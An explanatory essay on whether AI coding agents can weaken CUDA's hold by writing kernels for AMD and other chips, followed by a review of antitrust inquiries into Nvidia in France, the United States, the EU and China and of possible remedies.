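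Porting a kernel from Nvidia chips to AMD chips takes more than translating commands. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 have similar ratings for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and the same memory speed. But Hazy Research's *AMD GPUs go brrr* (2025) explains that a fast kernel for the AMD chip has to keep its data closer to the arithmetic units and use smaller matrix instructions. Some of the chip's instructions for moving data behave in ways that AMD hasn't documented. An agent that can run thousands of small experiments may be good at discovering this behavior.

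### Infinity's ten hours

In August 2026 Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, told Business Insider that its agents had recreated CUDA-like software for the chip company d-Matrix in 10 hours. Benzinga's *This One-Year-Old Start Up Built a CUDA Rival in Just 10 Hours* (2026) repeats the claim. Infinity's own press release, which Webull carries as *Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding*, makes the narrower claim that 10 hours after first gaining access to d-Matrix's Corsair chip, the agents had matrix multiplication running on all 32 of its computing units, at up to 92% of the chip's theoretical peak. The release adds that within 10 days they had three open language models running, with every layer written from scratch.

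That is impressive if correct, but it doesn't replace CUDA. The chip was built for matrix multiplication, which is also the operation programmers understand best. CUDA includes debugging tools, networking software and many other libraries as well. d-Matrix already had its own programming kit, Aviator, which supports custom kernels.

Infinity reported these results itself, as The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia's tightest grip on AI* points out, and human engineers set the agents' direction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company checks its software with tools that compare results bit for bit and detect kernels that overwrite the wrong memory. These are sensible precautions, though an outside test would be more convincing. Infinity has a strong interest in reporting good results because it earns a share of the performance gains it delivers to chip makers.

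d-Matrix would lack a network comparable to Nvidia's even if it had a perfect set of kernels. It has adopted NVLink Fusion, which connects other companies' chips to Nvidia's systems. Nvidia says this gives chip makers access to its networking, software and supply chain. A rival can therefore do without CUDA and still depend on Nvidia for other parts of the system.

### Checking, tuning and examples to learn from

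Business Insider also spoke to skeptics, according to a summary by 凤凰网科技. One of them, Bing Xu, sold an AI software company to Nvidia and left Nvidia in April 2026 to found another. He says that agents can generate a lot of code quickly but that verifying it is the main bottleneck. He thinks CUDA has the best tools for verification, so agents may work better on Nvidia's platform and strengthen its position.

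A fault in AMD's software shows why verification is hard. Shan and colleagues found that when a server handled certain numbers of requests at once, DeepSeek-R1 produced fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on a test of school mathematics. The cause was a kernel that used memory without clearing it first. AMD fixed this in June, but the model still scored about 80% with exactly 64 simultaneous requests, compared with 94% at all other levels. Testing with only 32 and 128 requests would not have revealed the drop.

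Chris Lattner, whose company Modular now belongs to the chip maker Qualcomm, thinks people greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He says writing code is a small part of the job and tuning it for heavy use is harder. He adds that few people write chip software, so models have far fewer examples of it to learn from than of ordinary programming.

The shortage of examples is worse for Nvidia's rivals, because most public kernels are in CUDA. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven models on kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and found that the models did poorly on platforms that appeared less in their training data. KernelBench tests models on writing CUDA kernels, so companies that use it to improve their models make them better at CUDA in particular. If agents then publish more CUDA code, the imbalance could grow.

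AMD has some protection against this. HIP resembles CUDA, so a model that can write one can often write the other, and Shan and colleagues think AMD benefits from having published the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels. Infinity claims that its agents also succeed on chips that rarely appear in training data. That is plausible where an agent can consult a manual and test its guesses on the chip, but it takes more attempts and more chip time.

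Nvidia uses agents too, and Ankit Patel, a vice president there, says they speed up work on CUDA and let the company test it on a larger scale. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) describes their use in its hardware work. Xu argues that the outcome depends on whether rivals catch up faster than Nvidia moves ahead. But the absolute quality of a rival's software may matter more to a buyer than how far it trails Nvidia's. If AMD's kernels improve from 60% of a chip's potential to 90%, while Nvidia's improve from 90% to 95%, many more customers can save money by switching.

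Better software can close only part of the gap between AMD's chips and Nvidia's. Over 25 days in March 2026, updates to vLLM made AMD's MI355X 7.7 times as fast at serving Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. That brought it to 67% of the speed of Nvidia's B200 in a single server. But Nvidia's 72-GPU rack still produced about five times as much output per GPU as the MI355X, largely because its fast links let the GPUs share the work in ways that most of AMD's setups didn't attempt.

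### A capsule network proposed today

New methods often come with a kernel tuned only for Nvidia's latest chips, as Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300* observes. Agents could write an AMD version the same day. The benefit could be larger for an idea that has no kernel at all.

Someone who invented the capsule network today could probably get a correct and reasonably fast kernel from an AI agent in an afternoon. Routing by agreement is a chain of ordinary steps, and GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch most often on such chains. Nair and Jiang's far more limited tool already sped up several of those steps by fusing them, and an agent could also write the backward pass, which their tool handled badly. The researcher could check the kernel's results against PyTorch, which can run capsule networks, though slowly.

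The check would need to include vectors at or near zero. Squashing a vector without changing its direction involves dividing it by its own length, which for a vector of zeros means dividing zero by zero. Random test inputs between 0 and 1 would almost never reveal this problem, but capsules in deep networks often "die" and output values close to zero. A kernel tested only on such random inputs could pass every test and then fail after hours of training, and the researcher might blame the idea rather than the kernel.

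A good agent might also get around what once seemed to be a hardware limit. In 2019, Zhang, Wang and colleagues doubted that software alone could fix routing, because the votes for a batch of images didn't fit in a GPU's on-chip storage. But each image's routing is independent of the others. One image's votes contain 184,320 numbers, which take up 369 kilobytes at 16 bits each or 184 at 8 bits. AMD's new MI455X has 320 kilobytes of fast local memory in each of its processor clusters, so a kernel could keep one image's 8-bit votes there through all three rounds of routing. The researcher would have to train a network to test whether routing still works at 8-bit precision.

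Other limits would remain. The rounds of routing would still have to run in order, a classical recurrent network would still read one token at a time, and tensor cores still couldn't skip scattered zeros. Researchers made recurrence fast by changing the model, but an agent that has to match a reference's outputs can't do that. An agent without that constraint could propose a different model, but someone would then have to test whether that model learned as well as the original.

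A fast kernel would have let researchers run experiments in less time and discover the problems with routing accuracy and dead capsules sooner, but it would not have fixed them.

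## Antitrust cases against Nvidia

AI agents could weaken CUDA's hold on customers by making it cheaper to switch to other chips. Competition authorities could also weaken it by ordering Nvidia to change its licenses or sales terms, or by blocking its acquisitions. Authorities in France, the United States, the European Union and China are investigating the company. By early December 2026 none had announced a final decision against it, and CUDA features prominently only in the French case.

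### Market share and profit

Nvidia accounts for "well over 70%" of AI accelerator sales by most estimates, according to The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, which gives no source for the estimates. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 75% in the financial year that ended in January 2025. At that margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 would cost about $7,500 to make.

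Neither figure proves abuse. US law lets a monopolist charge whatever its customers will pay, and European authorities rarely act against high prices alone. A large share and a high margin could come from lock-in, a better product or a shortage of chips. Gross margin also leaves out the cost of research and software. Nvidia gives CUDA away and recovers the cost through chip sales, so part of the margin pays for the software.

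Market share also depends on which products count. Suppose Nvidia sells 75 of every 100 accelerators on the market, and cloud companies build another 25 for their own use. Nvidia's share is 75% if only sales count and 60% if the cloud companies' own chips count too.

In February 2026, The Capitol Forum's *EU Nvidia Scrutiny Intensifies with New Questions on Data Center Components* reported that the European Commission had asked companies how to define the products used in data centers, and whether those products are equivalent to similar ones used elsewhere. The distinction between the two is less clear in universities than in commercial data centers, because many researchers train their models on gaming cards. Two unnamed sources described the Commission's questions as part of an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. An authority usually has to settle such definitions before it can show that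 a company is dominant, so the questions don't reveal what conduct, if any, the Commission objects to.

### When good software becomes unlawful exclusion

Under US law, a company with monopoly power may keep it by having the better product but not by shutting out rivals. The most useful precedent for CUDA is the case against Microsoft, which a federal appeals court decided in 2001. Most programs ran only on Windows, so people bought Windows, which led developers to write more programs for it. Huang's "CUDA flywheel" works the same way. The court examined what Microsoft had done to protect the Windows loop and did not treat the loop itself as an offense.

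One of those acts involved Java, a programming language designed to work on any operating system. Microsoft built its own incompatible version, which the court accepted because it ran programs faster. But the court ruled that Microsoft had broken the law by misleading developers into thinking that programs written with its Java tools would also run on other systems.

By this reasoning, Nvidia may make its kernels as fast as it can, even if they run only on its own chips. To win a case, the government would need to find other conduct, such as a threat, an exclusive contract or a license term that hurts rivals without improving the product.

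European law puts heavier duties on dominant companies. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. It held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outside developers, refusing to make another company's app work with it can be illegal, even if the other company could do business without the platform. CUDA is also a platform for outside developers, but the ruling was about apps that run on the platform, and Nvidia welcomes those. AMD would want CUDA programs to run on AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's, which is a much bigger demand.

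### France

In September 2023 French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices during an inquiry into cloud computing that later led to a separate case about Nvidia. In mid-2024 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on competition in generative AI. heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance* quotes the authority's concern about the industry's reliance on Nvidia's CUDA software, "the only one that is 100% compatible with the GPUs essential for accelerated ...". The authority was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

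In describing CUDA, the authority assumes much of what it would have to prove. CUDA fits Nvidia's GPUs best because Nvidia makes both, and AMD's GPUs have their own software. Dependence on CUDA is a problem for competition only if customers can't realistically use other chips. That is plausible for a university group with a small budget and a lot of CUDA code, but not for Anthropic, which runs its models on several companies' chips.

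The opinion studies the market and makes no finding against Nvidia. It lists price fixing, limits on production, unfair contract terms and discrimination as risks, without attributing them to any company. heise online's heading "Illegal price fixing" makes these risks sound like evidence of a crime.

Reuters reported in 2024 that France's competition authority was preparing to charge Nvidia, which would have made it the first in the world to do so. On July 9, 2026, the authority's head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that the investigation was nearing its end. His staff must then either close the case or issue a statement of objections, a formal set of accusations, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. If they issue one, Nvidia could respond in writing and at a hearing, and a separate panel would then decide the case. According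 to The Next Web, this stage often takes a year or more.

Neither step had become public by early December. On December 4 the authority hosted competition officials from the G7 countries in Paris to discuss the key inputs for AI. But its notice of the meeting, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026), doesn't mention Nvidia.

### The United States

The US Justice Department began investigating Nvidia under President Biden. The inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and its chip sales, including whether it pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CUDA is not on that list, though questions about sales could lead to it. In November, the Chinese technology outlet DoNews relayed a Semafor report that the inquiry was continuing, with no sign of criminal charges. In a separate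 investigation, the department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness over the smuggling of AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a company that designs chips for running trained models, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. Stan values the deal at $20 billion, and Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, values it at $17 billion. Companies have to report large mergers to the government in advance, and the government can try to block them. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia licensed the technology and hired the executives, instead of buying Groq, to avoid a review.

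Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that this may be hard to prove because merger law is mostly about who controls a company, and a non-exclusive license transfers no control. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. The government would have to show that the deal worked like a merger anyway. It could seek fines, but it probably couldn't undo the deal.

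Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system promoting innovation and benefiting consumers. That doesn't answer whether Groq can still compete without the people who designed its chips. Researchers have lost little so far, since Groq accounts for only 0.5% of the chip mentions in AI papers. The longer-term loss could be greater because Groq's chips, unlike GPUs, hold a model's weights in memory on the chip, which avoids much of the waiting for data that slows GPUs when they generate text. If Groq stops developing this design, researchers will have one less alternative to the GPU. If Nvidia develops it instead, far more people might get to use it, though probably through Nvidia's software.

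The other deal is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models and data. The companies agreed to the deal in September 2026 and expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. Officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals.

Nvidia has promised to keep the Hugging Face platform open. Removing a rival's models would be easy to notice, but favoritism in software updates would be harder to detect. Hugging Face also publishes software, including kernels for AMD's chips, and a new owner could release the Nvidia version of each update months before the AMD version. The delay would matter less to large companies, which can write the software they need, than to small research groups, which often use whatever works when they download a model.

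The government has a stronger legal position here than in the Groq case. Because this is an ordinary acquisition, the government can sue to block the deal before it closes, and would only have to show that the deal is likely to harm competition.

### China

China's case concerns networking equipment. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose products let thousands of processors work together. China's market regulator approved the purchase on seven conditions and kept two of them secret. The other five cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal*.

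In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both China's antitrust law and the conditions, and said it would investigate further. It did not explain which conditions Nvidia had broken or how. One may have been the requirement to keep supplying Chinese customers, since US export rules had by then barred Nvidia from selling them its best chips. If so, Nvidia could not have obeyed both governments. The announcement came during trade talks between the US and China. Without the regulator's reasons, the finding is weak evidence that Nvidia abused its position.

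In December 2026, John Moolenaar, a senior US lawmaker, said Nvidia's top lawyer had told Congress that the company agreed not to move critical technology to the US in return for China's approval. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the secret conditions (*Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval*, 2026). The claim matters more for national security than for competition.

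### Bundles, licenses and loyal customers

Nvidia sells GPUs, network equipment and software that it designed to work together. Bundling them would be a problem if customers who wanted only the GPUs had to take the rest or pay a penalty for refusing. Nvidia generally argues that the combined system works better, and the speed of its 72-GPU rack supports this. Nvidia also lets other companies' chips connect to its fast links through NVLink Fusion. But a technical benefit wouldn't justify every contract. Punishing a customer for buying another company's network switches would be hard to defend, even if Nvidia's rack is excellent.

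CUDA's license bans decompiling programs to translate them for other companies' chips. This is the clearest example of a restriction that doesn't benefit the product's users. Nvidia would probably argue that it paid for the compiler and libraries and may decide how people use them.

An authority would also have to show that the clause makes a difference, since developers can still convert their own source code. The clause matters most to customers with compiled programs whose source code they can't get. It may be partly unenforceable in the EU, where the law sometimes allows people to decompile software to make programs work together, whatever the license says.

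The Justice Department's question about pressure on buyers suggests a further theory, that Nvidia rewards customers who stay loyal. Lock-in can make even a modest loyalty discount very hard for a rival to match. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a customer needs 100 chips, and Nvidia's list price is $30,000. The customer's existing code ties it to Nvidia for 60 of them, but it could buy the other 40 from AMD. Nvidia offers 10% off if the customer buys all 100 from Nvidia, which brings the total to $2.7 million. If the customer splits the order, it pays the full price for 60 Nvidia chips, or $1.8 million. AMD then has to supply the other 40 for no more than $900,000, or $22,500 each. It needs a 25% discount to match Nvidia's 10%. The general formula is

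highest price the rival can charge = list price × (1 − discount ÷ share of the order open to rivals)

If the customer's code tied it to Nvidia for 90 of the 100 chips, AMD would have to give the other ten away.

To judge such discounts, European authorities often ask whether an equally efficient rival could still cover its costs. At Nvidia's 75% gross margin, a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make, so a rival with the same costs could easily afford to charge $22,500. But the rival couldn't cover its manufacturing costs if it could compete for less than about 13% of the order. Counting the cost of developing the chip would raise that threshold. Nvidia's high margin, though it makes the company look powerful, would therefore help it defend a loyalty discount.

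The European Commission has already lost one major chip case because of the test. In 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving rebates to computer makers that bought most or all of their processors from Intel. A lower court canceled the fine, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024 because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival.

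No authority has publicly accused Nvidia of offering discounts like this. When chips are scarce, Nvidia wouldn't need discounts to reward loyal customers, because it could deliver to them first. Prices wouldn't show this, so investigators would have to compare delivery dates and read emails. Nvidia has said that it complies with competition rules and competes on the merits of its technology. It would have a good defense if its records show that it allocated scarce chips without regard to whether customers also bought from rivals.

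Investments could have a similar effect to discounts. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia may face an antitrust suit over arrangements that help smaller cloud companies pay for its chips. Under these arrangements, money can go from Nvidia to a cloud company and back to Nvidia.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a database that could help find such circles, described in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Their program searches public documents for links between organizations, such as who supplies or invests in whom. By October 2026, it had processed over 13,000 documents and found about 9,700 organizations. Cen and colleagues note that some circles are a sign of a healthy industry, while others may indicate anti-competitive behavior. Public documents seldom show which, because they leave out private deals and most contract terms. The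 important term to look for would be one that stops a cloud company from buying AMD's chips.

AMD also pays customers to choose its chips, through its investment in Anthropic and the stock rights it gave OpenAI and Meta. Such payments give buyers another option when they come from a small supplier, but they can reduce buyers' options when a dominant supplier makes them and demands exclusivity in return.

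### Possible remedies

France's competition authority could fine Nvidia up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be billions of dollars. A fine alone wouldn't change how CUDA works or who may use it, but the authority could also order Nvidia to change its behavior, or accept binding promises instead of imposing a fine.

According to heise online, the French authority suggested that the EU could use the Digital Markets Act, its law on large digital platforms, to regulate companies like Nvidia. The outlet adds that this could force Nvidia to open CUDA to AMD and Intel. The act applies to a list of services, such as app stores and cloud computing, that doesn't include software for programming chips, so the EU might have to extend the law first.

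"Opening CUDA" could mean several things, with very different effects on Nvidia's incentive to invest:

| Remedy | What rivals would gain | Likely effect on Nvidia's incentive to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the ban on translation | Legal certainty for tools that run compiled CUDA programs on other chips | Small, since Nvidia's own chips would keep their tuned software |
| Publishing full specifications and giving notice of changes | Compatible libraries that are easier to build and keep up to date | Moderate, since new features would give Nvidia a shorter lead |
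| Sharing the source code of Nvidia's libraries | Years of tuning work to study and adapt | Largest, since Nvidia would be paying for work that improves its rivals' chips |

Nvidia funded CUDA for about ten years before the software made money, and it would have had less reason to do so if it had expected to have to share the results with competitors. US courts take this concern seriously and rarely force a company to give competitors access to what it has built.

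However, the concern is easy to overstate for Nvidia's fastest code. Specialists had to rewrite FlashAttention for the B200 because the H100 version didn't suit it, and AMD's chips differ even more. Sharing Nvidia's source code would therefore help rivals and hurt Nvidia less than it might seem. Competition can also encourage investment, because Nvidia would have to keep improving its software to hold on to customers who could leave more easily.

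An authority could try to limit the risk without forcing Nvidia to hand over anything it has built. It could start by banning the translation clause and watching whether customers switch. It could also forbid Nvidia to punish customers who mix its GPUs with other suppliers' equipment, as China has tried to do for networking through its conditions on bundling and interoperability.

### Evidence of harm to research

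None of the four authorities has published evidence that Nvidia's conduct has harmed research. The French opinion comes closest by warning about dependence on CUDA, but it doesn't identify a method that researchers abandoned because of that dependence. The American questions are about deals and buyers, and China's conditions are about equipment and supply.

Prices would be a poor measure of this harm. A student who uses a university cluster for free pays nothing extra if Nvidia raises its prices, but may still give up on an idea because no one has written the kernel it needs or because the cluster's AMD chips can't run it. Competition law recognizes harm to innovation as well as higher prices. To prove harm to innovation, an authority would have to show what researchers would have done if Nvidia had behaved differently, which is as difficult as showing that an abandoned idea would have succeeded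 on another chip.

Unlike academics, antitrust authorities can demand internal documents. Nvidia's files might show whether it delayed support for a method because that method also ran well on other chips. Records from universities and cloud companies could show how often they rejected cheaper hardware because of code written for CUDA. Hugging Face's records might show how long users of each kind of chip wait for a working version of a new model.

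CUDA's license probably won't provide such evidence, because researchers usually publish their kernels as source code, so nobody has to decompile them. The license's ban on translation is more likely to have hurt companies that depend on closed commercial programs.
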